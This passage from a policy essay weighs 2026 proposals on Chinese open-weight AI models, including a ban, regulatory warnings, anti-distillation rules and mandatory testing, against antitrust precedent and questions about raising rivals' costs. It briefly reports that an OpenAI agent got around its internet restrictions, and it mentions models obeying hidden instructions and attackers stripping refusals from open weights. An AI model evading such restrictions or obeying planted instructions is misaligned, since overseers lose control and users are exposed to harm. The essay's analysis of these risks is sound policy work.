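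American antitrust law restrains companies from conspiring against competition, but under the *Noerr–Pennington doctrine*, named after two Supreme Court cases, they can generally lobby for a law that hurts their rivals, even if that is their purpose. In *Noerr*, decided in 1961, railways had run a publicity campaign for tighter restrictions on long-distance lorries, warning of damage to roads and hazards to other drivers. They disguised some of their material as the work of independent citizens' groups. The lorry companies sued, and the Court ruled that antitrust law doesn't forbid such campaigns. It reasoned that officials need information from the people a law would affect, many of whom have a financial interest, and that citizens have a right to petition their government.

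*United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) is even closer to the theory of raising rivals' costs. A small coal company alleged that the miners' union and the large mining companies had together persuaded the Secretary of Labor to set a higher minimum wage for firms that sold coal to a big government buyer. The large companies could afford the wage, while small ones might have to leave that market. The Court held that joint lobbying of this kind was legal even if the lobbyists meant to eliminate competition.

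A company loses this protection if its petition is a *sham*, such as a baseless lawsuit filed only to burden a competitor with the expense. A sincere attempt to get a selfish law passed isn't a sham. The law would usually protect an AI company's lobbying whether it asked for a good rule or a terrible one, so avoiding an antitrust case over that lobbying isn't evidence that its proposals are fair or unfair.

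Companies get less protection from antitrust law when they write rules through private bodies. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipes out of a private association's electrical code, which many states and cities adopted as law. The steel interests recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic, and the proposal to approve it failed by four votes. The Supreme Court held that antitrust immunity for lobbying didn't cover this conduct. If AI companies come to run a standards body like the one Hassabis proposed, voting there on which models count as dangerous could carry more legal risk than asking Congress for the same rule, depending on how much of the decision the government keeps.

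## Applying the tests to the 2026 dispute over open-weight models

American officials and AI companies spent much of the summer of 2026 arguing about Chinese open-weight models. Each measure they discussed would have hurt some company's competitors, and people on every side accused their opponents of protecting a business. People often lumped four of these measures together, but the six questions give a different result for each.

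### How the dispute began

In mid-July the Beijing company Moonshot AI began offering Kimi K3. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*, the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding (writing the parts of a website that users see), at roughly 40% lower cost. Moonshot planned to publish the weights on 27 July, which would let American businesses run K3 without paying an American developer. Government testers found K3 well behind the best closed models at hacking, so it came closer to matching American models as a commercial product than as a tool for cyberattacks.

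Officials were already considering restrictions. In *6 months to live for open models*, published on 12 July, Nathan Lambert (2026), who writes a newsletter about open models, described White House discussions of an executive order. He expected it to cover only Chinese models and government use. After K3 appeared, news outlets reported a broader idea, banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction foreign developers that stole from American ones through distillation.

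Three days later Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, shared an open letter opposing restrictions. In Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the 25 original signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argued against prohibition because defenders need models comparable to those that attackers use. OpenAI and Google signed within days. Microsoft's copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than 270 signatories as of 3 August. Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*.

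Amodei answered on 27 July in a post on Anthropic's website. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression, a risk he thought didn't depend on whether the weights were open. His secondary worry was that people would use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and he thought open weights could increase that risk. He asked for tighter controls on chip exports to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models.

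### Banning American businesses from using Chinese models

*Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) gives two aims for the reported ban: preventing a crippling cyberattack and preserving America's lead in AI. The ban would do little to prevent an attack. Amodei objects that attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so a ban would protect American AI companies from competition without stopping the people he worries about. Lambert, who opposes Anthropic on most of this dispute, similarly argues that anyone with bad intentions could easily get the models unless China banned them too.

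A ban based on origin would treat a small Chinese translation model the same as K3, and it would leave an American model with K3's abilities and weaknesses on sale. Moonshot couldn't escape the ban by making K3 safer. The independent evidence doesn't support such a broad rule, since American government testers found real differences between Chinese models in how well they resist jailbreaks and hijacking.

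A ban would give honest businesses some protection. A company that runs a Chinese model might be harmed by instructions hidden in an email, or by harmful behaviour that the developer built in. Testing every model for resistance to hidden instructions would address the first problem and also identify vulnerable American models. Built-in behaviour is harder to find by testing, so a ban based on origin is easier to defend for a company that runs a power grid than for one that sells shoes.

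A company that downloads open weights and runs them on its own computers pays the developer nothing. This weakens another argument supporters could make, that a ban would slow Chinese developers by cutting off American money. A ban would mainly hurt American businesses that host these models or build products with them. Developers such as Moonshot do earn money by selling access through their own services, but a rule about those services would cut off that income more directly.

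The danger explains little of this burden, and one of the reported aims is openly competitive. A general ban would therefore be mostly rival-targeted.

Anthropic and OpenAI would both have gained from a ban, so their opposition counts in their favour under the cost-incidence test, but not by much, because they gave up little by speaking out. Masnick (2026) observes in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that attention had quickly turned to the absence of the three leading closed developers from the letter.

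### Warnings meant to create doubt

Dean Ball, who helped design the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and now works at OpenAI, expected something subtler than a ban. Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* reports his view that the administration would eventually settle on creating regulatory risk around Chinese models as "their best strategy". Sacks questioned whether Ball was advocating regulatory capture, which would benefit his new employer. Ball then explained that he wasn't recommending what he called "ill-justified soft-law discouragement" of Chinese models. (*Soft law* means official guidance that isn't legally binding.)

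Ball's first remark was a forecast, and people can forecast policies they dislike. The measure is still worth examining because officials could adopt it without passing a law.

Doubt about future regulation can drive away a developer's customers even if nobody bans its model. Suppose a bank would save $2 million a year by switching to a Chinese model. An official then hints that regulators may object to such models, and the bank's lawyers estimate a 10% chance that it would have to replace the model within a year, at a cost of $30 million. The expected loss of $3 million exceeds the saving, so the bank stays with its American supplier. The Chinese developer has lost a customer without learning what was wrong with its model, and it has no official decision to appeal.

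A warning can be fair if it identifies a flaw. NIST found that DeepSeek's agents were far more likely than American ones to obey hidden instructions, a flaw that customers could check for and DeepSeek could fix. Officials who want to inform businesses could publish such results for every widely used model, including American ones. If they issue a warning without giving evidence or a way to clear a model, the burden is rival-targeted, because a Chinese developer cannot remove it by making its model safer.

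Ball had also pointed out that several agencies, including the Pentagon, already block their employees from using Chinese AI, and that this had sent regulated companies a message. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called Ball the industry's "village idiot" and said the restrictions came from a democratic process. Michael has a point about accountability, since Congress or a court can examine a formal restriction on government computers. That defence wouldn't cover a campaign of hints aimed at private companies.

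### Acting against distillation

Distillation, or training a model on another's outputs, takes much less computing power than developing the same abilities from scratch. Amodei argues that it lets Chinese companies build much better models than their limited chip supply would otherwise allow, and can bring them within a few months of the American frontier. In a June letter to the Senate Banking Committee, Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign against Anthropic so far.

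On several of the six questions, a rule against deceptive, large-scale copying would do better than a ban. It concerns conduct, so a developer can comply by stopping. It could also apply equally to an American company that did the same thing to Moonshot. However, it is hard to decide which danger the rule addresses. Anthropic loses customers if a competitor copies Claude's skill at writing advertisements, but nobody is in danger, whereas the public has a reason to care if the competitor copies Claude's hacking skill and publishes the weights.

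Mike Masnick, who writes for the technology blog Techdirt, rejects Bessent's description of distillation as theft. He regards it as learning from observed results, much as the American developers trained their own models on other people's writing. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit over pirated books, which weakens its claim to be a victim of theft. A law that punished copying from AI companies but excused copying by them would fail the question about equal treatment. But the settlement has no bearing on whether a distilled model can break into a hospital's network.

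Masnick also doubts that Moonshot could have copied Fable 5, which had been available only briefly before K3 appeared, and he expects distilled models to stay behind the frontier. He may be right about both, but an open-weight model can be dangerous even if it is behind the frontier.

Lambert calls the campaign against distillation "regulatory capture" because the only proposed solutions would greatly benefit the companies that want them. He complains that Anthropic has made strong policy recommendations while publishing little technical evidence. He thinks Anthropic is effectively asking for a ban on nearly all Chinese open-weight models in the United States, since products built on those models depend on the models continuing to improve. He adds that if Claude is so dangerous that copying it threatens national security, Anthropic should secure its service or stop selling access.

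This last argument leaves out how distillation works. Ten million answers could each be harmless, such as a correction to a student's program, but together help a developer train a capable hacking model. Anthropic can therefore, without contradicting itself, sell individual answers and object to somebody harvesting them. Lambert's argument about responsibility is stronger, because the company selling access sees the accounts and can limit how much each one uses before asking the government for help.

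He is also right about the evidence. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) reports Bessent's statement that officials had found watermarks from American models in Chinese systems. Watermarks are patterns that identify a model's output. Independent researchers could check that claim, and an auditor could inspect Anthropic's account records without publishing them. Until someone does, the case depends on the claims of a company that stands to gain and a government that is threatening sanctions.

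The assessment then depends on the remedy. If government sanctions on Moonshot made it illegal for American companies to use K3, Lambert's description would be accurate, and the result would be the ban that Amodei says he opposes. Penalties for fraudulent accounts would be much narrower. The open letter's signatories accept "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" against unlawful extraction, and Amodei says this is what he had in mind. The two sides therefore agree on more than their tone suggests. A narrow rule would be defensible as ordinary commercial law, but it would count as a safety rule only if it focused on dangerous abilities or state programmes seeking a military advantage.

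### Testing every sufficiently capable model

Mandatory testing is the hardest case. Amodei wants testers to examine sufficiently capable models for biological, cyber and alignment risks before release. (*Alignment* is how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend.) The rule would cover open and closed models from any country and exempt less capable ones. He writes that testing should establish whether open models are riskier and whether developers can fix that, and that lawmakers shouldn't decide it in advance. He mentions modular training, which Anthropic and the company AE Studio have researched, as one possible fix.

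In August Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow frontier companies down and help smaller competitors, often by exempting companies below a certain revenue or training cost. Sacks, who objects to the whole idea, responded that a regulatory agency would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that license drivers. He predicted that models would queue for approval and that the rules would be a handicap against China, which wouldn't adopt them. Kahn (2026) replies in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that big restaurant chains probably find safety rules easier to follow, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants.

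Amodei's and Kahn's arguments are both incomplete. An exemption for small companies helps a startup with a modest model, but not an open-weight developer big enough to threaten Anthropic. Kahn's restaurant example shows that competition can survive inspections, but a restaurant that fails can clean its kitchen and reopen. An open-weight developer may be unable to make the only repair the inspector will accept.

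Sacks is partly right about China. American regulators can't directly stop Moonshot from publishing weights, and Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global and include the Chinese government to be effective. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons is possible because China would benefit too. If China stays out, the rule will remove less danger, but that doesn't make it a trick against foreign rivals, since it would burden American developers.

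Lambert's more specific objection is that he expects a government review to move far more slowly for open models than for closed ones, partly because closed models are easier to secure and partly because their makers lobby better. In July he thought the most likely outcome was a ban or indefinite delay for any open-weight model meaningfully more capable than GPT-5.5 or GLM-5.2. A testing law could have that effect without mentioning openness, depending on where it sets the pass mark, what evidence it accepts and who runs the tests.

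### A pass mark that open weights can meet

A regulator can limit the harm a release may cause or require particular safeguards, and these two rules can treat the same models very differently. In a hypothetical example, the harm limit allows a release that would add no more than 10 serious attacks a year, and the safeguard rule requires safeguards that stop 95% of attacks.

Without safeguards, a closed model would add 100 attacks. Its filters and account bans reduce this to five, unless someone steals the weights. An ordinary open-weight model is less capable and would add 40 after users remove its refusals. Another open-weight model would add eight because its developer kept dangerous material out of the training data.

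| Model | Chance of theft | Expected attacks added | Limit on harm | Required safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, well guarded | 5% | 9.75 | Pass | Pass |
| Closed, poorly guarded | 10% | 14.5 | Fail | Pass |
| Open-weight, ordinary | Not applicable | 40 | Fail | Fail |
| Open-weight, filtered training data | Not applicable | 8 | Pass | Fail |

With a 5% chance of theft, the expected number for the closed models is 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 5 = 9.75.

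The limit on harm blocks the ordinary open-weight model even though the closed one is more capable. The danger explains this result, though a critic might call it favouritism, and the same limit also blocks the closed developer with poor security. Under the safeguards rule, the poorly guarded closed model passes and the safest model in the table fails, which the danger can't explain. A closed developer that insisted on such a rule after learning its effects would deserve suspicion, however neutral the wording.

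Real regulators can't count future attacks this precisely, so they would have to use substitutes, such as whether a model lets a novice complete the difficult steps in making a pathogen. They could still choose substitutes that track the harm, and avoid requirements such as continuous monitoring by the developer, which an open-weight model fails regardless of what it can do. Anthropic's draft bill leans toward this approach, because it defines the danger by deaths and financial damage.

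The pass mark must also be high enough that the proposer could fail. thezvi points out that the major laboratories already test their models before release and doubts that the proposed tests and audits would have any real effect. If every closed frontier model passes automatically, Anthropic only pays a fee and files some paperwork, while an open-weight developer risks losing its product. A demanding test is fairer to that developer than a lenient one that only open models can fail.

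### Evidence and testers

For an open-weight model, the right evidence is what an attacker could do with it after removing the refusals and training it further. The law has to describe that attacker, as OpenAI did when it tested gpt-oss. Without a limit on the attacker's skill and budget, a developer would have to prove that nobody could ever make its model dangerous, which is impossible. A government with billions to spend could train a dangerous model from almost any starting point, so it doesn't need the released weights.

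Closed models should face an equally realistic attacker. Testers would try to jailbreak the public service, and auditors would check how well the developer guards the weights and who can get in without permission. Lambert cites a report that outsiders obtained access to Anthropic's Mythos during a very limited private trial. A test that assumed perfect security for closed models and the worst possible user for open ones would make open models look riskier by design.

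Some of the evidence has to come from outside model testing. Amodei worries that in biology, capable models will help attackers far more than defenders, whereas the letter's signatories believe that broad access helps defenders. Amodei wants pre-release testing to settle such questions, but a test can only show what a model enables a person to do, not how fast a country would manufacture a vaccine or whether small hospitals would install a security fix. Regulators would need public-health and security data for that. They should also set the pass mark before they know which company's model will be the first to approach it.

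The burden of proof also matters. Uncertainty alone can keep an open-weight model off the market if its developer has to prove it harmless, but the government may act too late if it must wait for proof of harm. It would be reasonable to require the tester to show first that the model has a specific dangerous ability, so that an open-weight developer at least knows what to fix. The developer would then have to show that it has removed the ability or can control it.

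Anthropic's proposals differ on who should do the testing. In June, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommended that each frontier developer engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. By November, Amodei was asking for government agencies or licensed outsiders to do the testing. An evaluator hired by a developer has a reason to please it, especially if the developer is a large company that can offer more repeat business. If the government assigned the tester, closed and open-weight developers would face the same standard.

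Lambert's fear about slow reviews is easy to check once reviews begin, because the tester could publish how long each model waits. The law could also set the same deadline for everyone. Open-weight models may need a little longer, because the tester has to try modifying them. But if they waited three months while closed models waited three weeks, the extra work probably wouldn't explain the whole difference.

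Government testing carries a political risk because an official with a grudge could use a safety test to punish a company, whether it sells closed models or gives them away. Axios reports that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in February after a dispute over using Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026), Amodei's June proposal would limit the blocking power to cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that speeds up those dangers, and would include protections against favouritism. Open-weight developers would need written reasons and a quick appeal even more than Anthropic would, because they have fewer ways to repair a model that fails.

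A lighter rule would be enough for most models, so the exemption for less capable ones is important. The alternatives are weaker for the most dangerous abilities. In July the administration was finishing a framework for developers to submit advanced models voluntarily, which a careless company could ignore. The open letter recommends protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", but with open weights, harm may be demonstrated too late to withdraw the model.

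The proposal's history doesn't suggest a simple alliance of closed developers against open ones. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a dispute over a Massachusetts plan to make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months. Anthropic had no obvious head start under that plan, because it had given fewer outside organisations access to its models than OpenAI had. It might still hope to gain from a federal test, and the details of the pass mark would be the place to look for such an advantage.

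### The verdicts

| Question | Ban on business use | Warnings to create doubt | Action on distillation | Mandatory testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the same danger treated alike? | No | No | If it also covers American copying | If theft and weak security count |
| Does the duty grow with the danger? | No | No | If it targets dangerous abilities | If test results decide |
| Is there independent evidence? | Some, but not for a general ban | Only if officials publish it | Little so far | Testing can supply much of it |
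| Can a rival escape by removing the danger? | No | No | Yes, by stopping | Yes, under a limit on harm |
| Would a lighter rule work as well? | Yes, for most businesses | Yes, published test results | Perhaps, better account controls | Not for the most dangerous abilities |
| What does the record show? | Security mixed with competition | A forecast, disowned as advice | Pressure from a company that would gain | Closed developers divided |
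| Verdict | Mostly rival-targeted | Rival-targeted without evidence | Mixed, depending on the remedy | Risk-targeted if the pass mark measures harm |

### The letter's signatories

The companies that signed the open letter have commercial interests too. Tom's Hardware found that none of the 25 original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, so restrictions on open weights would have hurt their business without protecting any product they sold. It also reported that the model developers among them, including Meta, Mistral and Reflection, already published weights. That may not have been true of Reflection, which, according to Lambert, had not launched a public model as of twelve days before the letter.

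Nvidia's interest is the clearest. Customers who run an open-weight model on their own machines need chips, and Tom's Hardware points out that they have no in-house chips to use instead. Huang has said that open models already produce a quarter of all tokens, the pieces of text that models generate. Forlini adds that OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend less on Nvidia, which makes other customers more valuable. Amodei's preferred policy of blocking chip sales to China would directly reduce Nvidia's sales.

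Others gain in different ways. Replit, which sells a coding service built on other companies' models, told Forlini that Chinese models put welcome pressure on prices. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in startups that benefit from cheap models. The letter also asks the government to expand startups' access to computing and to invest in shared datasets and tools. Several signatories could expect to benefit from that spending.

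None of this makes their argument wrong, just as Anthropic's interest doesn't make testing wrong. Hospitals can benefit from open weights even if Nvidia does too. But the six questions apply to a request for no restrictions as much as to a request for new ones. If an open-weight model helped somebody attack a water company, the victims would bear most of the cost, while the companies that profited from the model's spread might pay nothing. The letter accurately describes the lasting risk of released weights but gives no point at which a model would be too dangerous to publish.

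The letter is also selective about the evidence. It says that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and the break-ins of 2026 support this. It says much less about modified open models that attackers run in private, where outsiders can't detect failures either. Independent testing would address both problems, and the letter doesn't rule it out.

OpenAI and Google signed although a ban on Chinese open-weight models would have helped them sell access to their own. This looks like a small sacrifice, because they joined after their absence had attracted attention and neither had to change its business. OpenAI may also have had its own reasons to resist official control over which models companies may offer, as it had just worked closely with the government before it could release GPT-5.6 Sol. But signing does fit the company's earlier position. Its *AI progress and recommendations*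 argued that most developers and open-source models at roughly that time's level of capability should face minimal new burdens.

### The costs that proposers accepted

In June 2026, export controls forced Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks. The White House had flagged a security vulnerability, and Anthropic disputed how serious it was. The company lost sales, but not by choice, so the episode isn't evidence that it is willing to make sacrifices. It does show that the government can take a closed model off the market, which it couldn't do with published weights.

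Anthropic's later actions are more informative. In July and again in November, Amodei asked Congress to create mandatory tests, and the November plan would let regulators block models, including Anthropic's. A company that only wanted to hurt competitors might hesitate to give that power to an administration that had just used export controls against it. But a law with defined grounds and procedures could also protect Anthropic from another sudden shutdown, so the request is consistent with both self-interest and concern about safety.

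The statements Anthropic and OpenAI published on 30 November offer better evidence, because they concern dangers the companies themselves pose. Amodei presented Anthropic's voluntary steps as showing that it believes in the rules it wants. The company postponed the main training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 others to follow. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* also reports that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems.

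Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait before using a newly trained frontier model in research on its successors. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) points out that this is shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. A sincere company might fear that waiting 90 days when others don't would only let less careful competitors pass it, but critics can give Anthropic credit only for the 14-day wait.

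The six-week delay is also smaller than it looks, because smaller research projects continue and will make up for part of it, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Diario TI describes the voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. But Amodei said the delay could grow if security hadn't improved enough by January, and the delay wasn't a response to an incident.

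Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November, at a valuation that *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) puts at $1.3 trillion. *Anthropic stock soars Monday as CEO pushes for federal regulations* (Nitzberg, 2026) reports that the price rose sharply on the day of the essay. Investors may have expected the proposed rules to hurt competitors more than Anthropic, as the theory of raising rivals' costs suggests. They may also have been reacting to unrelated news, and one day's price isn't enough to separate these explanations. Given the rise, though, critics shouldn't count the delay as an obvious financial sacrifice.

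Still, the November proposals fit a sincere motive better than the request for action on distillation does. The waiting period and the checks on internal training would fall on frontier companies, including Anthropic. The same essay also proposes tighter chip controls and stronger measures against distillation, which would hurt Chinese competitors. Someone judging Anthropic's motives has to consider all of these proposals together, and a company seeking only an advantage would have had little reason to include the waiting period.

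OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* asks for less from the law. In it, Sam Altman, who runs the company, and his co-founder Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI said its September pause in training and evaluation came at a "real competitive cost", and that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI wants shared standards partly so that cautious laboratories don't fall behind.

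The September pause deserves some credit, although OpenAI announced it after an agent had got around its internet restrictions. The proposed standards deserve less because, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports, they would depend on agreement between laboratories, with no named verifier and no penalty for breaking them.

OpenAI would base the thresholds largely on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word of a text. The company promised to publish its own figures despite their commercial sensitivity. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that the measure is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its figures from internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

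The proposal also leaves open how much it would burden open-weight developers. OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on *monitorability*, whether people can still supervise what a model does. An open-weight developer could pass on the same terms as OpenAI if testers measured this by examining the model before release, but no open-weight model could meet a standard that required the developer to watch the model in use.
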